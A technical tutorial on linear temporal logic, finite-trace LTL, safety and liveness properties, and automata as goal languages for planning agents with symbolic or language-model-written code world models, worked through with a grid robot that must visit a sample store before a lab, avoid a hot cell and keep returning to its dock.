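# Temporal logic and reward machines as goal languages for agents with symbolic world models

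## Symbolic world models and goals stated as a test on one state

Temporal logic, automata and reward machines are formal languages for stating what an agent should do over time, such as visit one place before another, never do a certain thing, or keep doing something. They are most useful for agents that plan, which choose an action by predicting where it would lead. A planning agent needs a world model, which predicts the next situation from the current one and an action. A symbolic world model describes each situation as a set of named variables with values (the robot's column is 3, the door is locked) and uses explicit rules to determine the situation that follows each action.

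The agent also needs a goal, and the simplest kind is a yes-or-no test on a single state. STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed at SRI International in 1971, used this kind of goal. Its input was an initial state, a description of the goal states, and a list of actions, each with the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. Most planning languages in use today build on that format. Planning researchers call a test on one state a reachability goal and a condition on the whole course of events a temporally extended goal, as in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022).

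### A robot on a grid

Take a robot on a floor of 10 by 10 cells. Four cells matter: the dock (D), where it starts and recharges; a sample store (S); a lab (L); and a hot cell (H) that would damage it.

```
9   . . . . . . . . . .
8   . . . . . . . . . .
7   . . . . . . . . . .
6   . . . . . . . . . .
5   . . . . . . . . . .
4   . . S . . . . . . .
3   . . . . . . . . . .
2   . . . . . . . . . .
1   . . . . . . . . . .
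0   D . . H . . L . . .
    0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9
```

The user wants the robot to visit the sample store before the lab, never to enter the hot cell, and to keep returning to the dock for as long as it runs.

A *state* is everything the model records about the world at one moment. In this example, the state is only the robot's position, so the model has 100 states, and none of them records where the robot has been. An *action* is one of the choices open to the agent. The *transition function* takes a state and an action and returns the next state.

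```python
s = (0, 0)                                  # a state: column, row
MOVES = {"north": (0, 1), "south": (0, -1), "east": (1, 0), "west": (-1, 0)}

def T(s, a):                                # the transition function
    x, y = s[0] + MOVES[a][0], s[1] + MOVES[a][1]
    return (x, y) if 0 <= x <= 9 and 0 <= y <= 9 else s
```

A move off the edge leaves the robot where it was. Those lines are a complete symbolic world model. They are also an executable program, which makes them a *code world model*. In current research, a language model usually writes the program.

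A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a *run* is the sequence of states that results from following one.

```python
def policy(s): return "east"

run = [(0, 0)]
for _ in range(6): run.append(T(run[-1], policy(run[-1])))
```

This run goes along the bottom row from (0, 0) to (6, 0). It follows a simple policy, a function of the current state that returns the same action everywhere. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) uses a much broader definition, in which a policy maps the entire history of states and actions, plus the current time step, to a probability distribution over actions. Such a policy can send the robot one way before its first visit to the sample store and another way afterwards.

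### Actions with uncertain results

The function `T` is deterministic: each state and action have exactly one successor. Real wheels slip. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, allows for this by giving each state and action a probability distribution over next states. Suppose that one command in ten has no effect:

```python
def P(s, a): return [(0.9, T(s, a)), (0.1, s)]
```

A fixed list of six "east" commands now brings the robot from the dock to the lab with probability $0.9^6$, or about 0.53, because a single slip leaves it a cell short. A policy based on the robot's current position can repeat "east" until the robot reaches the lab, which happens with probability 1 and takes about 6.7 steps on average. This is why people who work with MDPs usually look for policies rather than fixed plans.

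In a deterministic model, a policy that does not randomise produces one run from each starting state, and that run either meets the requirement or fails it. In an MDP, the same policy can produce many different runs from the same starting state. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) therefore scores a policy by its *satisfaction probability*, the probability that a run under it meets the requirement.

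### Propositions, labels and traces

The user talks about the lab and the dock, but the model uses coordinates. *Propositions* connect the user's terms to the model's states. A proposition is a named yes-or-no fact about a state, such as "at the lab", and a *labelling function* returns the set of propositions that are true in a given state.

```python
PLACES = {"sample": (2, 4), "lab": (6, 0), "hot": (3, 0), "dock": (0, 0)}

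def L(s): return {name for name, cell in PLACES.items() if cell == s}
```

*Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) spells out the possible labels for two propositions a and b: the empty set, {a}, {b} and {a, b}. Four propositions allow sixteen labels. Only five of them occur on this floor, because the four places are different cells and the other 96 cells have the empty label. (A labelling function can also take a whole transition as its input, a convention common with reward machines.)

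A labelled MDP is an MDP with a label attached to each state. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) defines it as a tuple $(S, A, P, s_{init}, \Lambda, L)$ of states, actions, transition probabilities, an initial state, propositions and a labelling function. Applying $L$ to each state of a run in turn gives the run's *trace*.

```python
trace = [L(s) for s in run]
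# {dock}, {}, {}, {hot}, {}, {}, {lab}
```

The languages in the coming sections take only the trace as input. Two runs with the same trace get the same verdict even if their coordinates differ, so a requirement can only concern facts that someone has made into propositions. On the grid, the labels come from an exact lookup, but a physical robot would have to get them from cameras and other sensors, which are sometimes wrong.

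### How a language model writes the program

A person can write the grid model in a minute. For richer worlds, two groups independently proposed in 2024 having a language model write the program and testing it against recorded experience.

In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), an agent first acted at random. For every transition, the system stored the state, action, reward, next state, current goal, and whether the episode had ended. After at least ten actions, GPT-4 received a random subset of these records and wrote a transition function and a reward function in Python. The system then tested the program on all the stored transitions. If any prediction was wrong, the system returned the program to GPT-4 for debugging, along with the transitions it had failed to reproduce. An ordinary planner runs the program as a simulator, so GPT-4 never simulates the world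 itself.

In one of their learning runs, the task was to pick up a green box in a grid of rooms. An early version of the program moved the agent one cell forward unless a wall stood there, so the planner tried to send the agent through a locked door. In the actual game, the agent stayed put. GPT-4's next version added a check that returns the state unchanged when the cell ahead holds a locked door.

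Early on, the agent has recorded few transitions, so a great many programs fit them. Some of those programs make the goal unreachable, and a planner that uses one of them cannot find a plan. Tang and colleagues therefore added a condition, which they call optimism, that some sequence of actions must lead from the start to the goal under the written model. The agent follows that sequence until it reaches the goal or meets a transition that the program predicted wrongly, which is then used to repair the program. They derived that if the planner is optimal and the true rules are among the programs under consideration, the agent needs at most $D(K+1)$ actions to reach the goal. $D$ is the length of the shortest route between the two states that are farthest apart, which on the robot's floor is 18 steps from corner to corner. $K$ is the size of the largest set of transitions in which none follows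 from the others.

The name "code world model" comes from *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024). Each program has a function `step(s, a)` that returns the next state, the reward and a flag for the end of the episode. The researchers generated the programs from recordings and an English description of the environment, with no live interaction. For most of the 18 test environments, the recordings were five trajectories of random actions and five of moderately good play. The researchers tested programs on each recorded transition and used the share of correct predictions to guide a tree search over programs. At each step of the search, the language model wrote new lines, improved a program that predicted wrongly, or fixed one that crashed.

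Both 2024 systems assumed a deterministic world whose full state the agent can observe. Dainese and colleagues explain that if the same action can have several results, the recorded result is no longer the only right answer, so a test can't simply compare it with the model's prediction.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, got round this for board and card games. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and five recorded trajectories, and asked for functions that compute transitions, legal moves, observations, rewards, the end of the game and the odds of chance events. All of these functions are deterministic. Dice rolls and card deals enter as the moves of an extra player called "chance", so each recorded transition, chance moves included, again has one right answer. Error messages from failed tests went back to the language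 model until every test passed or the budget ran out. In the same style, the robot's slipping wheels look like this:

```python
def T_chance(s, a, slip): return s if slip else T(s, a)
# the "chance" player sets slip to True with probability 0.1
```

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij et al., 2025) learns randomness more directly. Its model is a weighted product of many small programs written by language models, and an agent used it to plan in the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

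By 2026 there was enough of this work for a survey to weigh it against the main alternative, in which a language model itself predicts each next state. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, recommend code wherever the rules are fixed and someone can write them down, as with games, software tools and the screens of an application. Code gives the same answer every time, and people can inspect and replay it. Where outcomes depend on open-ended everyday knowledge, they recommend the language model. The drawback of code is that every environment needs its own program, though one pipeline in their survey has already turned out more than 1,000 environments. The approach has reached robots too: in *Predictive Code Worlds* (2026) a coding agent writes both the robot's world model and its policy as code, and the model's predictions influence behaviour only after certification.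 (The name has also drifted. Chen, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Code World Model*, use it for a coding agent that keeps track of a game world while a video model draws the pictures.)

A program that passes its tests may still not be good enough to plan with, as *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) found for models tested on random play. For now, we assume the robot's model is correct.

### Planning for "at the lab"

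A *goal predicate* is a yes-or-no test on one state, and the agent meets the goal when it reaches a state that passes. For the robot:

```python
def goal(s): return "lab" in L(s)
```

Language models also write goals in this form. In the green-box task, GPT-4's first reward function also rewarded the agent for getting nearer to the box. Its final version returns a reward of 1.0 and `True` if the agent is carrying a green box in the next state, and 0.0 and `False` otherwise. The function takes the previous state and the action as inputs but uses neither.

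There is a good practical reason to keep goals this simple. The transition function stays the same when the goal changes, so one model serves any number of tasks. Tang and colleagues estimate that, once their agent has learned how an environment works, a new task costs at most one further call to the language model, to update the reward function. And any standard planner can use the result. The plainest is breadth-first search, which tries all one-step routes, then all two-step routes, and so on:

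```python
def plan(start):
    queue, seen = [(start, [])], {start}
    while queue:
        s, actions = queue.pop(0)
        if goal(s): return actions
        for a in MOVES:
            t = T(s, a)
            if t not in seen:
                seen.add(t)
                queue.append((t, actions + [a]))
```

From the dock, the search tests 28 states and returns six "east" commands. This plan satisfies `goal` and is the unique shortest route to the lab. Its trace is the one shown above, {dock}, {}, {}, {hot}, {}, {}, {lab}. The robot drives through the hot cell on its third move and reaches the lab without going near the sample store.

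Neither the search nor the model has a bug. The code represents what the user wants only in the line `"lab" in L(s)`, so deleting the other three labels, "sample", "hot" and "dock", from `PLACES` would not change the six commands that `plan` returns.

A programmer who noticed the problem might change `T` so that the robot cannot enter the hot cell. The search then returns an eight-move detour through the row above, which keeps the robot out of the heat. But the change makes the model false, since a real robot at (2, 0) that receives the command "east" will drive into the hot cell whatever `T` returns. The detour still misses the sample store, which lies three rows further up.

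The robot also stays at the lab instead of going on to the dock. `plan` returns as soon as one state passes the test, so the robot's plan has no command after the one that brings it to the lab. Similarly, reaching the goal in WorldCoder ends the episode.

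## Linear temporal logic and the requirements it adds: order, safety and liveness

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a formal language for stating what should be true over a whole run. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for specifying the behaviour of concurrent programs, and planning and robotics researchers later adopted it. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole trace, so it can cover the sample store, the hot cell and the returns to the dock, all of which the test `goal` left out. The logic is called "linear" because a formula concerns one sequence of events at a time, rather than the whole tree of possible futures, as in branching-time logics.

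### What the operators mean

LTL combines propositions such as "lab" with the ordinary connectives `not`, `and`, `or` and `->` (if … then). It adds four temporal operators: X for "next", U for "until", F for "eventually" (in the future) and G for "always" (globally). In logicians' symbols, a formula $\varphi$ has one of these forms, where $p$ is any proposition:

$$\varphi ::= p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi\land\varphi \mid \varphi\lor\varphi \mid \mathsf{X}\varphi \mid \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi \mid \mathsf{F}\varphi \mid \mathsf{G}\varphi$$

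LTL traces are infinite. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) extends a run that stops by repeating its final state forever. Under this convention, the robot's trace repeats {lab} forever after the six "east" commands.

Let $w[i]$ be the set of true propositions at step $i$ of the trace $w$, counting from 0, and let $w[i{:}]$ be what remains of $w$ after dropping its first $i$ steps. The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". The definitions in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* then come to this:

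$$w \models p \iff p \in w[0]$$

$$w \models \mathsf{X}\varphi \iff w[1{:}] \models \varphi$$

$$w \models \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi \iff \text{for some } j \ge 0,\; w[j{:}] \models \psi \text{ and } w[k{:}] \models \varphi \text{ for every } k < j$$

The connectives work as usual. $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ abbreviates $\text{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$, and $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ abbreviates $\neg\mathsf{F}\neg\varphi$, since $\varphi$ always holds if it never fails. In the examples below, "…" stands for an infinite sequence of empty sets.

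| Formula | Meaning | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| `X lab` | at the lab on the next step | {dock}, {lab}, … | {lab}, {}, … |
| `not lab U sample` | out of the lab until the sample store | {dock}, {sample}, {lab}, … | {dock}, {lab}, {sample}, … |
| `F lab` | at the lab now or later | {dock}, {}, {lab}, … | {dock}, {sample}, … |
| `G not hot` | never in the hot cell | {dock}, {sample}, … | {dock}, {hot}, … |

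`not lab U sample` means `(not lab) U sample`. It also fails on a trace that never contains "sample", because the right-hand side of an "until" must eventually be true. A variant called weak until, written W, drops that condition, so `not lab W sample` also holds if the robot stays out of the lab forever and never visits the store.

The order of the operators changes a formula's meaning. `G not hot` requires the robot to stay out of the hot cell at every step, whereas `not G hot` only requires it to be outside the cell at some step, so the drive through the hot cell satisfies the second formula. The two are easy to confuse. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, a survey by Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), gives an example in which a robot should avoid an epoxy floor, but the printed formula is "not always epoxy" instead of "always not epoxy".

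The meaning of "next" depends on what counts as a step. On the grid, each command is one step, but Tumova and colleagues start a new step only when the set of true propositions changes. Their formula `G (kitchen -> X room)` therefore requires the robot to go straight from the kitchen to the meeting room, however long it stays in the kitchen first. With one step per command, the same formula would allow the robot only one step in the kitchen.

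### The robot's specification

The user's first requirement, the sample store before the lab, looks like this in LTL:

```
(not lab U sample) and F lab
```

The "until" part requires the robot to reach the store and to stay out of the lab until then. Without `F lab`, the robot could visit the store and never go on to the lab. This part is easy to forget. Tumova and colleagues give the pattern `(not c U b) and (not b U a)` for "first a, then b, and only then c", but it also holds on a trace where c never happens.

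The shorter formula `F (sample and F lab)`, which many people would write instead, requires a visit to the store and then the lab, but it also allows an earlier visit to the lab. A robot that drives from the dock to the lab, then to the store, then back to the lab satisfies it, because the trace contains "sample" with "lab" somewhere after it. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a common specification problem, using a kitchen and an office in place of the store and the lab. The paper's correction adds `not office U kitchen` to the original formula. Once that condition holds, the original `F (kitchen and F office)` is equivalent to `F office`, so keeping the longer form does no harm. If an early visit to the lab doesn't matter, the shorter formula may be what the user means, but here the user has ruled out such a visit.

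The hot cell takes one more clause, `G not hot`, and the returns to the dock take `G F dock`. The nested operators are easiest to read from the outside in: at every step of the run, a visit to the dock is happening or still to come. If the robot visited the dock only finitely often, `F dock` would be false from the step after the last visit. So `G F dock` means infinitely many visits. The whole specification is

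```
(not lab U sample) and F lab and G not hot and G F dock
```

The plan that breadth-first search found for `goal` satisfies only `F lab`. The shortest way to satisfy the two order clauses, avoid the hot cell and return to the dock takes 22 commands: 6 to the store, 8 to the lab, and 8 back to the dock by way of row 1. The robot can then repeat "west" forever, which leaves it at the dock because it is at the edge of the floor. Every further step has the label {dock}, so this satisfies `G F dock`. A user who wants the robot to keep leaving and returning can add `G F not dock`.

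### Traces that end

Many tasks finish, and for those an infinite trace is artificial. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study LTLf, which has the same syntax as LTL but reads formulas over finite traces. Its semantics fits in a short program:

```python
def holds(f, w, i=0):        # is formula f true at step i of the finite trace w?
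    op, *args = f
    if op == "true":  return True
    if op == "prop":  return args[0] in w[i]
    if op == "not":   return not holds(args[0], w, i)
    if op == "and":   return holds(args[0], w, i) and holds(args[1], w, i)
    if op == "next":  return i + 1 < len(w) and holds(args[0], w, i + 1)
    if op == "until": return any(holds(args[1], w, j) and
                                 all(holds(args[0], w, k) for k in range(i, j))
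                                 for j in range(i, len(w)))

def F(f): return ("until", ("true",), f)
def G(f): return ("not", F(("not", f)))
```

The differences from LTL come from the last step, where `X f` is false for every f, even `true`, because no next step exists. The formula `not X true` is therefore true only at the last step, and De Giacomo and Vardi abbreviate it as Last. Last is never true on an infinite trace.

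Suppose the user wants the robot to leave the lab immediately after each visit, and writes `G (lab -> X not lab)`. A finite run that ends at the lab violates this, which the user may not have intended, because "next" is false on the last step whatever formula it applies to. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses both the ordinary, or strong, "next" and a weak "next" that is always true on the last step. With the weak "next", the run that ends at the lab satisfies the formula. The two operators agree on infinite traces, which have no last step.

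`G F dock` changes more drastically. On a finite trace, it is true exactly when the trace ends at the dock. The formula requires `F dock` to hold at every step, including the last, and since no step follows the last one, the robot must be at the dock then. Conversely, if the robot ends at the dock, `F dock` holds at every step. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that `F G dock` reduces to the same condition. The 22-command tour satisfies it because it returns to the dock once and stops, but a robot that visits the dock a hundred times and finishes one cell away does not. "Always" and "eventually" are still useful together when a connective separates them, as in `G (lab -> F dock)`, which requires a visit to the dock after every visit to the lab.

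LTL can encode LTLf. De Giacomo and Vardi add a proposition, Tail, that is true for the length of the finite trace and false forever after. They rewrite each "next" and "until" so that the condition it requires must come true while Tail still holds.

LTLf can describe the world model as well as the goal. De Giacomo and Vardi write a whole STRIPS planning problem as one formula, with clauses for the initial state, each action's preconditions and effects, and the facts that each action leaves unchanged. They write the goal $g$ as `F g`, and a plan exists exactly when some finite trace satisfies the formula.

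*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach for agents that see a grid world only as images. A neural network turns each image into propositions such as "the agent is in cell (1, 2)", and LTLf rules define the transitions. For example, if the agent is in cell (1, 2) and moves right, and cell (1, 3) holds no wall, the agent is in cell (1, 3) at the next step. Other formulas express constraints (the agent is never inside a wall) and goals. Truth values lie between 0 and 1, and in one version "eventually" takes the maximum over all steps and "always" takes the minimum. An agent can therefore plan by gradient ascent on the degree to which a plan satisfies the goal. The approach assumes a deterministic environment and complete, correct rules.

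### Why a test on one state is not enough

A goal predicate $g$ amounts to the formula `F g`. Perhaps a cleverer choice of $g$ could replace the order clauses, `(not lab U sample) and F lab`.

If the state is only the robot's position, a goal predicate can't tell whether the robot passed the sample store on its way to the lab. One run from the dock to the lab goes by way of the store, and another misses it by taking the eight-move detour through row 1. Both runs end in state (6, 0), and a goal predicate is a function of the state, so it returns the same answer at the end of both.

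This leaves open whether some other cell could pass $g$. Suppose $g$ captured the order, so that a run reaches a cell that passes $g$ exactly when the run satisfies the order clauses. The run by way of the store satisfies them, so it must contain some cell $c$ that passes. But the robot can drive to the lab first, avoiding the store, and then to $c$. That run breaks the order and still reaches $c$, so it counts as a success under $g$. The argument works for any $c$, because the robot can reach every cell on the floor from the lab.

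Adding a variable that records whether the robot has been to the store is enough for the order clauses, and the next section builds such memory systematically. But a condition that the agent meets on arrival cannot express "never" or "again and again", however much memory it uses. Suppose a test that reads the robot's entire history captures `G not hot`. Some run satisfies `G not hot`, so the test passes at some step $n$ of that run, and from then on the goal counts as met. If the robot instead drives into the hot cell after step $n$, the history up to step $n$ is the same, so the goal still counts as met, but `G not hot` is false. The same argument applies to `G F dock` if the robot drives to the far corner after step $n$ and stays there, since it never docks again.

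Both arguments hold only if the run continues after the test has passed. If the run stops there, a test that reads the whole history can determine whether any LTLf formula is satisfied, including formulas that use "never".

### Safety and liveness

A robot violates `G not hot` at the step when it enters the hot cell, and nothing it does later can repair that. It violates `F lab` only if it never reaches the lab, so there is no step at which the violation occurs.

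Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, named the two kinds of requirement. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In the paper's main safety example, one process puts messages into a buffer while another takes them out. The first must never add to a full buffer, and the second must never take from an empty one. Lamport later recalled starting from two properties that Robert Floyd had proved of ordinary programs, which were that a program never stops with a wrong answer and that it eventually stops. Few programs with several processes are supposed to stop, so Lamport had to generalize both properties.

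Alpern and Schneider made liveness precise. They treat a property $P$ as a set of infinite sequences. Write $w[{:}n]$ for the first $n$ steps of $w$, $u$ for any finite sequence and $v$ for any infinite one. Then $P$ is a safety property if

$$w \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists n\ \forall v:\ w[{:}n]\,v \notin P,$$

so that every violation becomes irreparable after finitely many steps. It is a liveness property if

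$$\forall u\ \exists v:\ u\,v \in P,$$

so that every finite beginning has some continuation that puts things right. The "good thing" in a liveness property need not be a single event. In `G F dock` it is an infinite collection of visits.

The definition of liveness covers all sequences, including those the robot cannot produce. `F lab` would therefore be a liveness property even if the floor had a one-way door that, once the robot went through, cut it off from the lab.

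Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider's example is "until". The formula `not lab U sample` isn't a liveness property, because no continuation can satisfy it once the robot has visited the lab first. It isn't a safety property either, because it is false if the robot never visits either place, even though the robot could still have satisfied it at every step. The formula is the conjunction of `not lab W sample`, which is a safety property, and `F sample`, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

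Their proof uses topology, but an argument about finite beginnings also works. Given $P$, let $\bar{P}$ contain every trace whose finite beginnings can all continue into $P$. This is a safety property, since a trace outside $\bar{P}$ has a beginning that cannot continue into $P$, and every trace with that beginning is also outside $\bar{P}$. Let $L$ contain the traces in $P$ together with all traces outside $\bar{P}$. The intersection of $\bar{P}$ and $L$ is $P$. $L$ is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in $L$. If a beginning can continue into $P$, that continuation is in $L$. If it cannot, all its continuations are outside $\bar{P}$ and therefore in $L$.

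The robot's specification splits like this:

```
safety:    (not lab W sample) and G not hot
liveness:  F sample and F lab and G F dock
```

A robot that never leaves the dock satisfies both the entire safety part and `G F dock`. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) warns about this kind of incomplete specification with a classic example from concurrent programming. The specification says that two processes must never be in their critical sections (the code that only one may run at a time) simultaneously, but omits the requirement that a process trying to enter must eventually get in. A program that never lets either process in then meets the specification.

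One might hope to recognise a prohibition by looking at each requirement on a list separately. A second theorem of Alpern and Schneider's shows that this fails. As long as there are at least two states, every property is also the intersection of two *liveness* properties. Take these two requirements:

```
G not hot or F G dock
G not hot or F G lab
```

The dock and lab requirements are both liveness properties because, whatever the robot has done so far, it can still satisfy the first by going to the dock and staying there, and the second by going to the lab and staying there. The robot can't stay in both places, so the two requirements together are equivalent to `G not hot`.

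Safety and liveness properties are also proved differently. To prove a safety property such as `G not hot`, one shows that `not hot` holds at the start and that no action makes it false. To prove a liveness property, one usually finds a quantity that measures the distance to the good event and shows that it keeps shrinking. In the deterministic model, under the policy "always east", the agent's distance to the lab is 6 at the dock and falls by one with every step, which proves `F lab`.

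### The classes of Manna and Pnueli

`F lab` and `G F dock` are both liveness properties, although one visit to the lab satisfies `F lab` and no finite number of visits to the dock satisfies `G F dock`. Manna and Pnueli use a finer classification, based on applying a test on finite traces, such as "the last step is at the dock", to every finite beginning of an infinite trace. The four basic classes require the test to pass every time, at least once, infinitely often, or every time from some point on. Boolean combinations give two more classes. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* lists a seventh at the bottom of the hierarchy, the finitary properties, which can always be decided after a fixed number of steps.

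| Class | Condition on the trace | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | the first $H$ steps settle the matter | `not hot and X not hot` |
| Safety | every beginning passes the test | `G not hot` |
| Guarantee | at least one beginning passes | `F lab` |
| Obligation | a Boolean combination of safety and guarantee | `F lab and G not hot` |
| Recurrence | infinitely many beginnings pass | `G F dock` |
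| Persistence | all but finitely many beginnings pass | `F G dock` |
| Reactivity | a Boolean combination of recurrence and persistence | `G F lab -> G F dock` |

Safety and guarantee both lie inside obligation, which is exactly the overlap of recurrence and persistence. Recurrence and persistence both lie inside reactivity, and every LTL formula expresses a reactivity property. Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata, has a function that returns the class of a given formula.

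A goal that the agent meets on arrival is a guarantee property, which means that some beginning of the run has to pass the goal's test. This is true even if the test can read the whole history. The robot's order clauses are guarantee properties, which is why memory was enough for them. `G F dock` is not, and Manna and Pnueli state that no finite Boolean combination of safety and guarantee formulas can express a requirement of this form. The robot's full specification is a recurrence property, because the recurrence class contains both safety and guarantee properties and is closed under conjunction.

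Some guarantee properties are not liveness properties. For example, `not lab U sample` is a guarantee property because a run that reaches the store without having visited the lab has satisfied it permanently, but as shown above, it is not a liveness property.

A single English sentence can land in several classes. Suppose the model also had a proposition "low", for a low battery, and the user wrote "if the battery is low, go to the dock". Adapting a list of Manna and Pnueli's, this could mean any of the following:

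- `low -> F dock` covers only a battery that is low at the start (guarantee).
- `F low -> F (low and F dock)` requires one visit to the dock after the battery first runs low, and ignores later warnings (obligation).
- `G (low -> F dock)` requires a visit after every warning (recurrence).
- `G (low -> F G dock)` sends the robot to the dock eventually and keeps it there for good (persistence).
- `G F low -> G F dock` lets the robot ignore any finite number of warnings (reactivity).

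Most users probably mean `G (low -> F dock)`.

The finitary properties are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties. If every violation and every success shows after finitely many steps, and only finitely many label sets exist, then there is a single bound $H$ such that $H$ steps are enough to decide every trace. (Manna and Pnueli use "finitary property" differently, for any set of finite sequences.) LTL is clumsy for this class, because stating that something holds for 100 steps requires writing out 100 terms, each with one more X than the last.

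Deadlines move a requirement down the hierarchy. Replacing `F lab` with "at the lab within 14 steps" makes the order clauses finitary. The robot can just meet this deadline, because the shortest route through the store takes 14 commands. A deadline on the returns, such as "at most 16 steps from one visit to the dock to the next", turns `G F dock` into a safety property, since a late return can be detected at a definite step. The robot can meet this deadline by making two trips, 12 steps to the store and back and then 16 to the lab and back. With any tighter limit, it could never visit the lab without crossing the hot cell.

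## Turning a formula into an automaton and joining it to the model

After each step, a planner working toward the robot's specification needs a record of what the specification still requires. If the robot has been to the sample store, it still has to visit the lab, and if it has driven through the hot cell, it can no longer succeed. An automaton is a finite-state machine that keeps this record. It reads the trace one label at a time, and its next state depends only on its current state and the label.

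### Rewriting the formula after each step

Formula progression takes a formula and one label and returns what the rest of the trace has to satisfy. Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza introduced it for planners in the 1990s. The rules below follow Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, with a line added for "or":

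```
prog(p)        =  true if the label contains p, otherwise false
prog(not f)    =  not prog(f)
prog(f and g)  =  prog(f) and prog(g)
prog(f or g)   =  prog(f) or prog(g)
prog(X f)      =  f
prog(F f)      =  prog(f) or F f
prog(G f)      =  prog(f) and G f
prog(f U g)    =  prog(g) or (prog(f) and (f U g))
```

The last three lines split a requirement into a part about now and a part about later. For example, `F lab` holds if the robot is at the lab now or if `F lab` holds at the next step.

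Suppose no clause of the robot's specification has been resolved yet and the next label is {sample}. The clause `not lab U sample` becomes `true or (true and (not lab U sample))`, which simplifies to `true` and drops out. `F lab` becomes `false or F lab`, which simplifies to `F lab`, and `G not hot` is also unchanged. `G F dock` becomes `F dock and G F dock`, which is equivalent to `G F dock` because `G F dock` implies `F dock`. The remaining formula is `F lab and G not hot and G F dock`. If the label were {lab} instead, the "until" clause would become `false or (false and …)`, which would make the whole conjunction false.

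Simplifying the formula matters as much as rewriting it. Without simplification, the formula can grow exponentially, and some formulas still do even with it. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, give computer-checked proofs that progression returns the right verdicts. A finite trace settles a formula as true exactly when the remainder holds on every trace, and as false exactly when the remainder holds on none. A program that uses this result must recognise such remainders. For example, `X lab or X not lab` is always true, but a simplifier that works one step at a time can't detect this until it has read another label. Amjad and colleagues describe a complete but slow method, which converts the formula and its negation to automata and tests whether either automaton accepts any trace.

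Simplifying also merges equivalent remainders. A simplifier that applies only the rules for "and" and "or" would treat `F dock and G F dock` as different from `G F dock`, and the robot's specification would then have seven remainders instead of the four it has with full simplification.

The number of remainders is always finite. Progression only recombines the subformulas it started with, so every remainder is an "or" of "and"s over a fixed set of building blocks. For LTLf, *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) uses this to derive a limit of $2^{2^b}$ remainders, where $b$, the number of building blocks, is at most twice the formula's length plus two. For a formula as long as the robot's, this limit is far larger than four, but it guarantees a finite-state machine. Each distinct remainder becomes a state, and progression gives the transitions.

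De Giacomo and colleagues proved that, for finite traces, progressing a formula through a history has exactly the same effect as moving the automaton's start state along that history. The progressed formula can be exponentially longer than the original, but its smallest automaton is never larger than the original's. This matters in practice for an agent that receives new goals while it is already acting. In their smallest plant-watering benchmark, a program that stored its automata and moved the start states added all 30 goals within the one-hour limit, taking about 9 seconds for each. A program that rewrote the formulas and rebuilt the automata every time added 19, taking about 155 seconds for each.

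### The robot's automaton

The four remainders of the robot's specification are these:

| State | What remains |
|---|---|
| waiting for sample | `(not lab U sample) and F lab and G not hot and G F dock` |
| waiting for lab | `F lab and G not hot and G F dock` |
| delivered | `G not hot and G F dock` |
| violated | `false` |

Applying the progression rules to each remainder and each label gives the transition table:

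| State | {} | {dock} | {sample} | {lab} | {hot} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting for sample | waiting for sample | waiting for sample | waiting for lab | violated | violated |
| waiting for lab | waiting for lab | waiting for lab | waiting for lab | delivered | violated |
| delivered | delivered | delivered, accepting | delivered | delivered | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

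The columns are the five labels that occur on the robot's floor. The other eleven follow simple rules. Any label with "hot" leads to "violated", adding "dock" to a label never changes the next state, and {sample, lab} would take the automaton from "waiting for sample" straight to "delivered".

The table includes the word "accepting" because of `G F dock`. In the state "delivered", the remainder is the same whether the robot keeps docking or never docks again, so the remainder alone can't show whether the robot succeeds. Abate and colleagues solve this with a second formula, which they call the breakpoint formula. For `G F dock`, it is the inner part, `F dock`. Each time the breakpoint formula progresses to `true`, the automaton emits a signal and resets it. A trace satisfies `G F dock` if it produces infinitely many signals.

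For the robot, the signal comes whenever the automaton reads "dock" in the state "delivered". Visits to the dock before the delivery need no signal, because leaving out finitely many visits doesn't change whether the robot visits infinitely often. If the robot had to spend two consecutive steps at the dock again and again, `G F (dock and X dock)`, the automaton would need extra states to record whether the last label contained "dock".

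This kind of acceptance is called a *Büchi condition*, after the logician J. Richard Büchi. The marks can be placed on transitions, as they are here and in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), or on states. Schewe and Tang point out in *On the Succinctness of Good-for-MDPs Automata* (2023) that moving the marks from transitions to states at most doubles the automaton's size. Here, the move would split "delivered" into two states, one for "has just docked" and one for everything else.

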